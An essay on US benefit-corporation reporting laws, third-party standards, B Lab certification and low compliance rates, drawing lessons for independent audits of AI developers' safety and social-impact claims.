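# Benefit-corporation reports as a model for independent audits of AI developers' safety and social-impact claims

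## What is a benefit report, and what must it contain?

A benefit report is the periodic report in which a benefit corporation describes and assesses its own social and environmental performance. A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal form commits it to a public benefit as well as to profit. Most American states offer this form, and most of those require the company to report every year and to measure itself against a third-party standard, which is a standard for social performance set by a body independent of the company.

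An outside body writes the "third-party standard" but does not inspect the company. The company chooses which standard to use, applies it to itself, awards the grade and writes the report. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Benefit report* (2017) makes this explicit: "The benefit company shall conduct the assessment."

Benefit-corporation laws make companies assess their own effects on society against an outsider's standard. The people behind these laws deliberately left out a third-party audit, in which an outside body examines the evidence and gives its own conclusion. This omission matters to anyone who looks to the benefit report as a model for AI developers, who publish a good deal about their own safety and social impact.

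### The legal form and the private label

The benefit corporation grew out of a certification scheme. B Lab, an American nonprofit that certifies companies as good corporate citizens, wanted those companies to meet a social and environmental standard and to adopt a form of governance that bound their directors to that standard. The governance requirement conflicted with ordinary corporate law. *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (Alexander, 2016) explains that directors of a traditional corporation must manage it for the financial benefit of the stockholders. So B Lab produced a template statute, the model legislation, and lobbied state legislatures to pass it.

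Maryland passed the first benefit-corporation law, which was signed on April 13, 2010, and took effect that October. Less than two years later, Clark and Babson (2012) counted seven states with such laws in *How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations*. Clark had drafted all seven, so the article is a good guide to what the laws were meant to achieve.

Under the model legislation, a benefit corporation must pursue "general public benefit", defined as a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole. Its directors must consider employees, customers, communities and the environment along with shareholders. The reporting duty follows from these two changes. Clark and Babson argue that shareholders of an ordinary company can judge its directors by the financial statements, but can learn little from them about whether a company has benefited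 society, so that has to be reported separately. Because social performance had no settled reporting conventions like those accountants use for profit, the drafters let each company choose its own standard, provided the standard meets some legal tests of independence and quality.

B Lab continued its certification after the new legal form was introduced, and people often confuse the two. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) found that a business-law textbook wrongly stated that benefit corporations need certification, and that the online marketplace Etsy had also confused the terms. A Certified B Corp is a company that holds B Lab's private certification. It need not be a benefit corporation, since B Lab accepts applications from any for-profit business at least a year old, whatever its legal structure.

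According to B Lab's *Benefit Corporations* page, a Certified B Corp must reach a minimum verified score, while a benefit corporation's performance is "Self-reported" and B Lab has "No role in oversight". The scoring system is now out of date. B Lab (2025) announced new certification standards in April 2025, and according to B Lab UK's *The new B Lab Standards (V2)*, they replace points with minimum requirements on seven topics, which a third-party assurance provider verifies. A company can therefore have outsiders check its social claims, but this is voluntary and at its own expense (B Lab lists fees from $2,000 a year, rising with revenue).

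### What goes into the report

Section 401 of the model legislation sets out what a benefit report must contain. New Hampshire enacted the section almost word for word, so *Preparation of Annual Benefit Report*, in the New Hampshire Revised Statutes, is a convenient place to read it in full.

The report starts with a narrative, in which the company must describe how it pursued general public benefit during the year and the extent to which it created any. If its articles of incorporation also name a specific public benefit, such as improving human health or promoting the arts, it must report the same for that benefit. It must disclose anything that hindered it from creating these benefits. It must also explain how and why it chose or changed its third-party standard.

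The report must then assess the company's "overall social and environmental performance" against the standard. Clark and Babson imagine a corporation that gives 95% of its profits to charity while it employs child labor and dumps hazardous waste. Despite its charity, such a company would be operating contrary to the benefit-corporation form, and a report that covered only its giving would not assess its overall performance. The company must also apply the standard in the same way as in earlier reports, or explain why it hasn't. It can switch standards between reports, even to an easier one after a bad year, but it must explain the change.

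Some states provide for a benefit director, a board member with particular responsibility for the public benefit. If a company has one, its report must include a statement from that director on whether the company acted in accordance with its public benefit purpose. In New Jersey, the director must state whether it did so "in all material respects". Auditors use the same phrase in their opinions on company accounts, but the benefit director is a member of the company's own board. According to B Lab, the statement should also cover whether the directors considered the people their decisions affect and, if they fell short, describe how.

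New Hampshire's statute also covers the benefit director's departure. If the director resigns, declines to stand again or loses the post, and has written to the company about the circumstances, the company must attach the letter to the benefit report. This is about as close as the statute comes to showing readers a dissenting view, and it depends on the director being willing to write one.

The company must also disclose in the report any connection between itself and the organization that sets the standard, including financial or governance ties that might materially affect the standard's credibility. This covers connections involving the directors and officers of either organization, anyone who holds 5% or more of the company's shares, and anyone who holds 5% or more of the governance interests in the standard-setting organization. The company must also report what it paid each director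 for serving as a director.

The report must disclose a fair amount, but very little of it has to be numerical. Murray's main complaint about the contents is that a company can meet the narrative requirements with general description, because it doesn't have to report quantities or use the same measures each year. The shortest report Murray collected in 2014 was two pages long, and another was fifty. Clark and Babson note that Vermont also requires companies to suggest specific actions that would improve their results, and has shareholders vote to approve or reject the report.

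### Deadlines, posting and filing

Under Section 402, the company must send the report to every shareholder within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year, or with any other annual report it sends them, whichever comes first. It must also post all its benefit reports on the public part of its website. A company with no website must give a free copy of the latest report to anyone who asks.

The public version can omit information that shareholders receive. *Availability of Annual Benefit Report* (2014), a section of the New Hampshire Revised Statutes that again follows the model legislation, lets a company remove directors' pay and any "financial or proprietary information" before posting the report. The section does not define "proprietary" or assign anyone to review what a company removes.

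Section 402 also requires the company to file the report with the state when it sends it to shareholders. Legislatures have been least willing to adopt this part of the section. In Murray's 2015 list, only eleven states and the District of Columbia require a filing, and the fees listed range from $10 to $75. Murray suspects that the other states did not want the administrative work. In those states, the company sends the report to shareholders and posts it on a website, but no public office receives a copy. Most states also set no specific penalty for failing to produce a report.

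### Why there is no audit

Under the model legislation, neither the report nor the assessment in it "needs to be audited or certified by a third party". States have copied this clause with small variations. It appears in the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Preparation of annual benefit report* and in the later text of the Oregon Revised Statutes. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Benefit report* adds a word, so that the assessment need not be "performed, audited, or certified by a third party". New Hampshire's legislature wrote that neither document "shall be audited or certified", which, read literally, forbids an audit. This seems more likely to be a copying error than an intended ban, but the wording remains in the statute.

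Clark and Babson write that the drafters "purposely omitted" verification, mainly because of its cost. A company can find a free standard, but nobody will verify its report for free, and an annual bill would put off the small businesses most interested in the legal form. Of the 100 active benefit corporations that Murray looked up in 2014, 24 didn't even have a website. Cost is a good reason not to require verification from businesses that small, but a much weaker one for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

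They also argue that the law doesn't require ordinary corporations to have their financial reports audited, so it shouldn't demand more of a benefit report. The premise holds for private companies, but companies listed on American stock exchanges must file audited accounts. For them, the same argument would seem to support auditing their benefit reports too.

Directors who publish false or intentionally misleading information already risk a lawsuit for fraud, and Clark and Babson consider this threat enough to keep reports complete and accurate. It may well deter outright lies, but it does much less to prevent generous self-assessments or convenient omissions. Even a lie has to be discovered before anyone can sue over it, and audits exist partly to discover lies.

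Their last reason is that they expect some benefit corporations to pay for verification voluntarily, to stand out from competitors. B Lab's certification shows that a market for this exists. But a voluntary check mostly attracts companies that expect to pass, so it reveals little about those that don't apply.

### Delaware's looser rule

Most American public companies have their legal home in Delaware. Alexander chaired the state bar committee that B Lab approached there, and recalls that the committee's first reaction was "far from positive". The governor and the secretary of state encouraged the committee to reconsider, and in 2013 Delaware passed its own statute and gave the form a different name, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Alexander came to support the form and later became B Lab's head of legal policy.

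The reporting rule is section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Legislators have amended the neighboring sections on directors' duties and lawsuits since 2013, but section 366 still has its 2013 text.

| | Model legislation, sections 401 and 402 | Delaware, section 366 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | At least every two years |
| Goes to | Shareholders, the public and the state | Stockholders |
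| Third-party standard | Mandatory | Optional |
| Publication | Mandatory | Optional |
| Filing with the state | Mandatory | None |
| Outside audit or certification | Not necessary | Optional |

"Optional" here means that a company may write the requirement into its certificate of incorporation or bylaws. If it doesn't, the board adopts its own standards, measures the company against them and sends the result to stockholders. Employees, customers and journalists have no right under section 366 to see it. Murray reports that B Lab thought this too weak, and B Lab still advises Delaware companies to publish their reports and use an outside standard.

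Delaware's wording is arguably better in one respect, because it requires "objective factual information" on the company's success in meeting the board's objectives. The model legislation has no equivalent requirement for its narrative. Delaware's statement must also set out those objectives, the standards the board has adopted, and an assessment of the company's success. A Delaware board that took the requirement for facts seriously could produce a more informative document than a company elsewhere that filled a few pages with description, though outsiders might never read it.

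Other states have mixed the two approaches. Colorado borrowed Delaware's term "public benefit corporation" but requires a yearly public report that assesses the company against a third-party standard. Iowa's statute, as it appears on the legal database Counsel Stack, also requires a yearly report, but the company's own board adopts the standards.

### How many companies owe a report

Nobody knows exactly how many benefit corporations exist. The best recent attempt at a count is *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, published in August 2026 by the Grunin Center at New York University's law school. The report is inconsistent even about how many states offer the form. One graphic shows 41 states and the District of Columbia, and another shows 42 and the District. The text names eight states without a benefit corporation law, which points to 42.

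The Grunin Center found usable public records in only 13 jurisdictions, which listed close to 7,000 benefit corporations. Colorado (3,057) and New York (2,170) account for about three-quarters of them. The total probably overstates the number in business, because only about 1,000 of Colorado's were in good standing as of April 2026 and several other registries don't clearly separate active companies from inactive ones. The total also omits many companies, because in sixteen states the researchers found individual benefit corporations or similar entities but no comprehensive public list. One of those states is Delaware, which they expect to be one of the main hubs.

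In much of the country, the public can't get a list of the companies that are required to report. People need such a list to find out which companies have failed to report, so its absence hinders enforcement as well as statistics.

### Comparable claims by AI developers

AI developers describe their own conduct in safety frameworks, system cards and mission statements. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and responding to given levels of risk. A system card is published with a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. Mission statements are broader, and closest to the "public benefit" of these statutes. OpenAI's mission, for instance, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, "benefits all of humanity". When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general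 of California and Delaware that its for-profit arm, a Delaware PBC, would publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress toward that mission. Section 366 requires less frequent reports and doesn't require them to be public. But the Grunin Center points out that OpenAI's commitment specifies no metrics, no method for choosing them and no external benchmark, so the company chooses how to measure its progress, as it does under Delaware law.

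## What makes an outside standard acceptable in law?

The third-party standard is the only part of a benefit report that must come from outside the company, so most benefit-corporation laws put conditions on it. The drafters of the model legislation took those conditions from criteria that standards organizations and regulators already used to identify good standards and certifications. Section 4-36-103 of the Arkansas code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, follows the model closely. It requires the standard to be "recognized", a term it does not define, and to be comprehensive, independent, credible and transparent.

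Not every state applies these tests. Delaware makes an outside standard optional, and in Iowa the company's own board adopts the standards. Murray also notes that words such as "credible" and "transparent" appear in the more recent statutes, so the wording that applies to a company depends partly on when its state passed its law.

### Comprehensive

A standard is comprehensive if it assesses the effect of the business on each of several groups. The Arkansas section identifies these groups by cross-reference, but the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1154*, a 2019 bill based on the same template, lists them: the workforce of the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers; its customers; the communities where any of these businesses operate; and the local and global environment. Directors must also consider shareholders, but the test leaves them out, presumably because they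 already get financial statements.

Without this test, a company could pick a standard that covers only what it does well. A clothing maker could measure itself against an organic cotton label and never mention wages in its suppliers' factories. A company knows better than its readers which topics would embarrass it, so it makes sense for the law to fix the list of topics in advance.

The legal test applies to what the standard covers and doesn't set a minimum result for the company. A benefit corporation can do badly on every topic and still satisfy the reporting rules if it reports the bad results. That is defensible in a disclosure law, but readers can't tell from a company's use of a demanding standard whether it did well.

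### Independent

Arkansas has three rules on the independence of the organization that develops the standard. The organization must have no material relationship with the benefit corporation. Owning 5% or more of the company's shares, for example, automatically counts as a material relationship. Industry representatives may hold no more than one-third of the seats on the organization's governing body, and "industry" includes trade associations and any business that the standard assesses. Finally, those businesses and associations may not "materially" finance the organization.

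The first rule stops a company from setting up its own standard-setter. The limits on seats and money address the risk that an industry sets up a friendly body to grade all its members. No single member would control that body, but it would have an incentive to keep its standard easy. The one-third limit lets people from the industry contribute their knowledge without holding a majority. Standards for AI would need a similar compromise, since many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them.

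Legislators have been more willing to soften this test than the others. The Missouri bill drops the limits on seats and funding, and requires only that the standard-setter is "not controlled by the benefit corporation". A bill in the Maine Legislature has the same phrase, which suggests a common source, perhaps a later version of the template. This wording removes most of what made the test useful, because a trade association could write the standard for its own members as long as no single member controlled the association.

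### Credible

An independent standard-setter could still know nothing about the subject, so Arkansas also requires it to have access to the expertise needed to assess a company's overall social and environmental performance. The standard-setter must develop the standard through a "balanced multistakeholder approach", with a public comment period of at least 30 days.

The consultation guards against a standard that reflects only one point of view. Managers know which measurements are practical, while workers and neighbors may know about harms that managers have missed or would prefer not to count. Their objections are also much easier to address before companies start using the standard.

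But this test covers only procedure. The standard-setter has to invite comments, but the Arkansas definition doesn't require it to answer them or explain why it rejected them. The Missouri bill replaces the 30 days with a "reasonable" period, which is harder for an outsider to check, though this change matters less than the one to the independence test.

### Transparent

The standard-setter must publish its criteria and the relative weight of each. It must also publish the names of its directors, officers, material owners and governing body, and the processes for revising the standard and changing the governing body's membership. It must account for its funding in enough detail to reveal potential conflicts of interest.

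The weights a standard gives its topics determine how much a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Suppose two standards cover the same topics, but one gives the environment 40% of the marks and the other gives it 5%. A heavy polluter might still get a respectable score under the second, and a reader who saw only the final score could not tell why.

This test also makes the others easier to check. An outsider needs a list of the governing body's members to work out whether industry holds more than a third of the seats, and needs the organization's accounts to judge who finances it. The Missouri bill keeps almost all of these disclosures, but requires weightings only "if any" exist. That seems reasonable, because a standard made up of minimum requirements may not have weights.

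### Changes of standard and ties to the standard-setter

Two of the rules on the report's contents support these tests. The company must apply its standard consistently or explain any inconsistency, and it must disclose its ties to the standard-setter. Florida's statute has typical versions of both rules.

The consistency rule makes it harder for a company to hide a bad year. If a company could change its standard, or its interpretation of the standard, without telling anyone, its reported results might improve while its conduct stayed the same. The rule allows changes because companies enter new businesses and better standards come along, but it requires an explanation so that readers have a chance to spot changes made for bad reasons.

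Murray points out that the statutes are less clear about what happens when a standard-setter changes how its own standard measures impact. A company may then use the same standard as last year and still produce results that readers can't compare with last year's. Murray suggests that companies or standard-setters choose at least a few quantities and commit to reporting them for a set period, perhaps five years. If standard-setters chose the quantities, readers could also compare companies that use the same standard.

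The disclosure rule covers ties that are too weak to violate the independence test but might still make a reader suspicious, such as a company director who also sits on the standard-setter's board. Banning every such tie would exclude many people with relevant experience, while disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount the result. But the company writes the disclosure itself, so a reader is unlikely to notice a connection it leaves out.

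### Nobody approves the standards

These tests are good on paper, but the company both chooses the standard and decides whether it passes. No official keeps a list of approved standards or rejects bad ones. *Benefit Corporation Legislation, Version 1.0* (Deskins, 2011) made this criticism of Maryland's original law, which "only prescribes an independent measurement structure; it does not install one".

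Murray cites the 2013 benefit report of Nella Terra Cellars, a winery, which named a person, "John Franco", where it should have named a third-party standard. Murray describes Franco as a "relatively unknown individual" and leaves open whether the choice was legal. It seems unlikely to have been legal under a statute like California's, which Murray quotes. One person could conceivably have the necessary expertise, but Franco would also have had to develop a standard with a range of stakeholders, hold a 30-day public comment period, and publish the criteria and the funding. Readers can't check a company against a person's name without a document that sets out the standard.

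It may have been an innocent mistake by a small business that misread the form. Either way, the law had no routine means of correcting it. Shareholders could perhaps have brought a benefit enforcement proceeding, the lawsuit that enforces these duties, but Murray doubts they would have much reason to. They can't recover monetary damages, and a cheap standard saves their company money. Customers and neighbors, whom the tests are partly meant to protect, generally can't sue.

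When Murray wrote in 2015, no court had settled what "recognized", "credible" or "transparent" means, or which standards are good enough. Murray also criticizes the statutes for not clearly explaining these terms. That is slightly unfair to Arkansas, whose definition runs to several hundred words, but the definition relies on other words that are just as open to argument. It doesn't specify how much funding counts as "materially" financing an organization, or how a standard-setter should balance its stakeholders.

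Murray compares this situation to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose failures showed the risk of relying on private graders that nobody supervises closely. The comparison is imperfect, because the agencies' ratings affected enormous investments and few people make large decisions based on a benefit report. Still, Murray sensibly proposes an extra fee on benefit corporations to fund a regulator of standard-setters. Murray admits that the fee might make the legal form less popular.

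A state could let companies choose freely from a list of standards that an official had checked against the four tests. The official would have caught the winery's mistake, and companies would keep most of their flexibility. There is some value in leaving the choice to them, because benefit corporations range from wineries to software firms, and a state agency might approve one mediocre standard and then neglect to update it.

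### B Lab's standard

Most of the companies that reported in the early years used B Lab's standard. Murray found about a dozen standards on offer, but seven of the eight benefit reports in the 2014 sample used B Lab's. The winery's was presumably the eighth. Eight reports is a tiny sample, but B Lab's standard had the advantages of being free to use and already well known to the sort of business that becomes a benefit corporation.

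Until recently, B Lab's standard was a long questionnaire that awarded points, and a company needed at least 80 out of a nominal 200 to become a Certified B Corp. Because the points were added together, strong areas could make up for weak ones. A company that treated its employees very well could certify with a poor environmental record. The standard could therefore pass the test for comprehensiveness because it covered all the topics, even though the final score hid the kind of weakness that the test is meant to reveal.

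B Lab also depends heavily on certification fees from the businesses it assesses. Its tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *B Lab* page, show that income from program services grew from $1.5 million in 2013, about a fifth of its revenue, to $22.0 million in 2023, or 74.5%. B Lab's *A Year of Impact in Motion* (2025) gives the share for 2024 as 90%. Neither source separates certification fees from other program income, but the fees are probably most of it.

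This may conflict with the Arkansas rule that assessed businesses cannot materially finance the standard-setter. B Lab's standard seems to fail if the rule covers those businesses as a group, but it probably passes if the rule covers each business separately. B Lab's *2027 Certification Fee Updates* lists an annual fee of $52,500 for a company in the United States or Canada with revenue just under $1 billion, which is less than 0.2% of B Lab's 2023 revenue. Larger companies have to ask for a price. The statute refers to "an association or business" in the singular, which favors considering each business separately, and a court would be reluctant to disqualify the most popular standard. But that reading allows an industry to finance its own standard-setter through many small payments, which seems to defeat much of the rule's purpose. The softer wording in the Missouri and Maine bills avoids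 the problem by omitting the rule.

### B Lab's critics

Chang (2024), in *Substance over Symbolism*, argues that B Lab's conflicts of interest cast doubt on the benefit-corporation laws. B Lab lobbied for laws that require companies to use an outside standard, and it supplies the leading one. Chang also criticizes B Lab's links with for-profit marketing businesses and its executives' pay. In 2014 its top officers earned over $200,000, compared with an average of $153,858 for chief executives of nonprofits with similar budgets.

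The pay comparison is weak evidence, since a nonprofit can pay its managers generously and still write a strict standard. (Chang also wrongly says that the model legislation requires third-party certification, which it expressly does not.) The dependence on fees is more worrying, because B Lab's income rises with the number and size of the companies it certifies. Under the 2027 prices, one company with revenue just under $1 billion pays as much each year as 35 of the smallest ones.

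Some of B Lab's members have accused it of being too easy on big companies. In 2022, thirty Certified B Corps joined a petition against its certification of the coffee company Nespresso. The soap maker Dr. Bronner's, which said it had the highest B Corp score in the world, announced in February 2025 that it was leaving because the "integrity of the B Corp Certification has become compromised". These complaints are hard to dismiss as hostility to the idea of certification, because they come from companies that had passed B Lab's assessment and benefited from its reputation, but they don't prove that fees influenced any decision.

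### The new standards

B Lab's best answer to its critics is its April 2025 standards, which replaced the points with requirements on seven topics:

- purpose and stakeholder governance
- climate action
- human rights
- fair work
- environmental stewardship and circularity
- justice, equity, diversity and inclusion
- government affairs and collective action

Under the new B Corp standards, high performance in one area can no longer make up for low performance in another (Pioneers Post, *B Corp launches new standards as ‘complete reimagining’ of certification*, 2025). The requirements vary with a company's size, sector and region. Each company must also complete a risk assessment, which determines how many extra requirements it must meet (B Lab, *The new B Corp Standards are here, and they mean (better) business*). B Lab expects companies to improve further after three years and again after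 five.

The new standards easily meet the 30-day consultation requirement. B Lab began consulting in December 2020, held 70 focus groups and received more than 26,000 pieces of feedback, including 16,637 from over 1,000 participants in 55 countries during the second consultation. B Lab reports that 71% of respondents thought the standards fit their company's goals, which suggests that many respondents were businesses. A separate Standards Advisory Council approved the final version in December 2024.

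It is less clear whether the new standards pass the comprehensive test. The statutory list includes customers, but none of the seven topics is specifically about them, so the answer depends on how well the requirements under other headings cover them. The change also shows the gap that Murray found in the consistency rule. A benefit corporation that used B Lab's standard both before and after 2025 can't meaningfully compare an old score of 95 with a list of requirements that it now meets or fails.

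B Lab used to write the standard, review each company's answers and collect the fee, but it has also handed the review to accredited outside auditors. B Lab UK's *B Corp Certification Pricing* names two, To-Cert and SCS, and describes their work as aligned with ISO 17021-1, an international standard for bodies that audit management systems. B Lab's *How does third-party verification impact the cost of certification?* says this change will cost companies more but argues that it will make the certification more credible.

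In B Lab's *2026 Pricing for Existing B Corps*, part of a recertifying company's total fee covers outside verification. From 2027, companies in the United States and Canada will pay the auditor directly. B Lab's online calculator puts the cost for a very small company at $1,600 to $2,080 for the first audit and $3,328 to $4,326 over the five-year cycle. B Lab no longer examines the evidence itself, but it still has a financial interest in the result because it will still collect an annual fee from each company that passes. Direct payment also makes the auditor depend on the company it audits for income, a familiar problem in financial auditing that AI audits would share.

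A benefit corporation that only needs a standard for its report can still use the new ones for free, without an audit.

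## Do benefit corporations publish the reports they owe?

Most benefit corporations don't publish the reports they owe, as far as anyone has measured. In the best-known count, 8 out of 100 companies had a report. A company can use a free standard and doesn't have to pay an auditor, so a small business could probably write its report in a few days.

### Murray's count

In July 2014, Murray looked for reports from benefit corporations that had formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. These states had some of the oldest benefit-corporation laws and provided formation dates for free. Murray's list had 123 companies, but 23 had dissolved, merged or become inactive, which left 100.

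Murray checked every page of each company's website or, if a company had no website, contacted its managers or registered agent by email or LinkedIn. Murray did this within a week because people in social enterprise tend to know one another, and a manager who heard about the project might have rushed to write a report.

| State | Formed by 2012 | Active in July 2014 | With a website | With a benefit report |
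|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 81 | 72 | 56 | 5 |
| Hawaii | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| New York | 18 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Virginia | 20 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 123 | 100 | 76 | 8 |

Of the 24 companies without a website, 22 never replied and the other two admitted they had no report. Murray counts the 22 as non-compliant because the law requires a company without a website to give its report to anyone who asks. Leaving them out would raise the compliance rate only to about 10%. Murray had expected between 30% and 60%.

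Murray's list of early benefit corporations was close to complete for these four states. It had 81 companies in California, where the state's own list for 2012 had 88, according to Staples and Sharma (2026) in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*. If these 100 companies had instead been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and even 15% is half of Murray's lowest guess. The larger uncertainty is whether these early companies resemble later ones, or companies in other states. The differences between the four states mean very little, because they come down to a handful of reports.

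### Later counts

In *Designed by law*, Cetindamar (2018) studied much the same generation of companies and found more reports, mainly by requesting them from the companies. Cetindamar checked B Lab's August 2014 list against state records and identified 151 companies that had become benefit corporations between 2010 and 2012. Only 15 (10%) had posted a report, but 19 more sent one after Cetindamar emailed the rest. Cetindamar calculates that the total of 34 is 27% of the companies able to report, but the paper's own table lists only 106 active companies, which would make it 32%.

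Some of those 19 companies may have written their reports after they got the email, which Murray tried to prevent by working quickly. Others presumably had a report but hadn't posted it. Either way, a customer or journalist who looked at their websites would not have found a report.

In the largest study, *Benefit Corporations: An Analysis of Social Benefit Reporting*, Wilburn and Wilburn (2019) checked whether 1,530 benefit corporations, identified through B Lab and the state of Minnesota, had published reports on their websites. Most had not, and many had no website. Some of these companies may still have complied with the law, since B Lab's list probably included Delaware companies, which can send their reports to stockholders alone. Wilburn and Wilburn did find some excellent reports, from companies that had focused on social responsibility before they became benefit corporations or that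 had B Lab's certification.

When Vermont's law was ten years old, four business students at the state university investigated why so few companies used it. In *Reinvigorating PBC Statute in Vermont*, Healey, Nachamie, Polonski and colleagues (2021) found fewer than two dozen active benefit corporations in the state. They write that "only a small fraction" of those were producing the annual report, but don't give an exact number.

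There doesn't seem to be a more recent national figure, so any claim about how many benefit corporations report today is a guess from old data. *Organizational Characteristics of US Benefit Corporations* (Berrey 2020) describes the companies and counts them, but doesn't count their reports. The Grunin Center also counts only companies, using UCLA law professor Andrew Verstein's Corporate Census, a database of about 100 million American business formations. Because the database has a separate category for benefit corporations, someone could use it to repeat Murray's study nationally.

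### Why so few companies report

Murray suggests that companies may not know about the duty, may lack the resources to comply, or may see no risk in ignoring it.

Some companies certainly did not know the rules. One, Farm from a Box, told Murray that it had no report because it was "in pilot mode without revenue yet", but the law makes no exception for companies without revenue. Murray adds that even corporate lawyers may not have known about the new legal form. But if ignorance were the main problem, compliance should have improved as the law became familiar. Murray was confident in 2015 that it was already improving, partly because people in the field had heard about the study. The results from 2019 and from Vermont in 2021 show little sign of improvement, although new companies form every year and each has to learn the rules.

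Many of the companies in Vermont knew about the law but said it offered little guidance on how to report. The complaint is fair, because the statute requires a narrative and lets each company choose its own measurements. But the lack of guidance may explain poor reports better than missing ones, since a confused company could still have published something.

Lack of resources is a more convincing explanation. About a quarter of Murray's companies had no website, while larger ones such as the clothing company Patagonia and Greyston Bakery did report. Many of the smaller ones were also close to failure, and a founder who is about to close the business is unlikely to spend time on a benefit report. Staples and Sharma followed companies that had started out as benefit corporations in California in 2012. Only 25 of 64 were still active in 2016, and 8 of 59 in 2025 (after excluding a few that had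 merged or changed form). Ordinary start-ups from the same year didn't do much better, with 16 of 88 active in 2025, so the legal form probably wasn't the cause.

Of the 76 companies with a website, 68 had no report on it. Rimon Law Group, one of the eight that did report, needed only three pages, and I suspect most of the 68 could have written a report that short if anyone had insisted.

None of the four states made companies file the report with a public office or set an express penalty for failing to produce one. Because enforcement was equally weak for every company in the sample, we can't tell from Murray's data how much difference enforcement makes. That would take a comparison between similar companies in states with and without penalties. Cetindamar's sample doesn't allow that comparison either, because New Jersey, the only state in it that Cetindamar says has a penalty, had two companies,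 one dissolved and the other in bankruptcy proceedings. Minnesota would also be hard to compare fairly, because it revokes the status of companies that don't file, which removes the worst offenders from the count.

The figures behind Murray's original guess offer a little indirect evidence that sanctions matter most. Murray cites estimates that 60% of 1099 forms, which inform the tax authorities of payments, are filed, and that small corporations file Form 8300, an obscure form about large cash payments, 42% of the time. Those corporations were also small, and many had probably never heard of the rule, but the tax authorities can fine them. The comparison is loose because the duties are very different. Sanctions also help with the other two problems, because a company that gets a warning letter learns about the law quickly and will usually find the time to write a few pages.

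### Missing, empty and false reports

A company can fail its readers by publishing no report, an empty report that says too little for anyone to judge the company by, or a false report that misstates facts or misleadingly omits them.

Anyone with a list of companies can find out which reports are missing. To recognize an empty report, a reader has to know what it should contain. A false report can be long, specific and full of numbers, so usually only an insider or someone with access to the company's records can expose it.

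Reports with little substance seem to be common. Half of the companies whose reports Cetindamar collected had written five pages or fewer. A quarter offered only general statements, and 14% gave detailed information with rich data. Some companies certified by B Lab reused what they had submitted to B Lab. The version on B Lab's website was mostly a score, which made companies easier to compare but showed little about what they had done.

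A report can break the rules and still be informative. Patagonia's 43-page report covered its parent company and several subsidiaries together, but Clark, who drafted the model legislation, told Murray that every benefit corporation, even a subsidiary, must produce its own report. A strict official could have faulted Patagonia while accepting a vague two-page report from a company with no subsidiaries.

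Minnesota is the best place to study the quality of reports, because companies file them with the state, and the Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025) links to each one. *Mandatory ambiguity* (Lucas, Scheve and Gehman, 2026) analyzes every report that Minnesota's benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024. It develops a scale with five dimensions of quality and uses a language model to score each report. It concludes that B Lab's certification makes reports longer and better.

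An earlier analysis by Lucas suggests that the outside check may not be the whole reason. Connor (2023) describes its results for reports from 2016 to 2022 in *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*. Certified companies wrote the most extensive reports. Uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab came next, although they had not passed its assessment, followed by companies that didn't mention B Lab. B Lab's questions may have given the second group a useful template, or companies that care about their social impact may be more likely to know about B Lab.

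Evidence from Italy is less encouraging. In *Sustainable but Not Accountable*, Riso (2025) scored a sample of Italian benefit corporations' reports and found that their quality was generally low and that third-party certification had little effect on it. The two studies use different scales and cover different legal systems, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the Italian findings make it risky to assume that certification will improve reports everywhere.

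Murray looked for the contents the statutes require, Cetindamar graded length and detail, and Lucas and colleagues scored the text. None of them set out to check whether the reports were true, and a company that invented its figures could have done well on all of these measures. The share of benefit reports that are false is therefore unknown, and reading more reports won't reveal it.

### Companies with lawyers and money

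Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ lawyers who know the reporting rules and staff who can write long technical documents. Unlike a start-up that has no website, they couldn't excuse a missing report by saying they didn't know the rules or lacked the money. But xAI's missing reports show that a well-funded company can still fail to comply.

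Large listed companies are a better guide to how such developers might behave. *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Kim, 2026) describes a study of more than 15,000 documents from over 2,100 companies in the Russell 3000, an index of American shares. The documents cover 1998 to 2023, and the reporting was voluntary. Kim and four co-authors used language models to measure how specific and quantitative each report was, and how much bad news and promotional "fluff" it contained.

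The number of reports rose sharply after 2015, but the average report became less specific, less quantitative and fluffier. Part of the decline came from companies that had just started reporting and published thin reports, but specificity and quantitative content also fell at companies that had been reporting for years. Companies with more years of reporting wrote more concrete reports, but little of this came from practice, and most of it came from differences that already existed between early and late starters.

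Kim thinks companies responded to the demands that outsiders could easily check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report or adopted a well-known framework, so failing to do so damages its reputation. There is much less agreement about how specific or candid a report should be, so a vague one attracts less criticism. Investors and campaigners pressed these companies to report. A privately held developer might face less pressure from investors, but journalists and researchers follow the most prominent AI companies closely and would probably notice a missing report.

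Legal advice won't necessarily make the reports more informative. *PBC Reporting*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, recommends that early-stage start-ups keep their first benefit reports "simple and minimally scoped for compliance", though it also recommends that boards regularly discuss their public-benefit measures. Minimal reporting is sensible for a small start-up, but a wealthy AI developer that took the same approach would publish its report on time and might still tell readers very little.

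For frontier developers, then, empty and false reports are probably a bigger danger than missing ones. Suppose a developer writes in a system card that a new model "performed well" on a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Without the questions, the score or the threshold for concern, that statement is empty. If the developer reports an impressive score but doesn't mention that it tested a version with stronger safeguards than the one it released, the report is false, and readers would have no way to tell.

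## What happens to a company that does not report?

In most states, no official takes action against a benefit corporation that fails to publish its report. To enforce the requirement, someone with a right to sue has to notice that the report is missing and take the company to court, and the law gives very few people that right.

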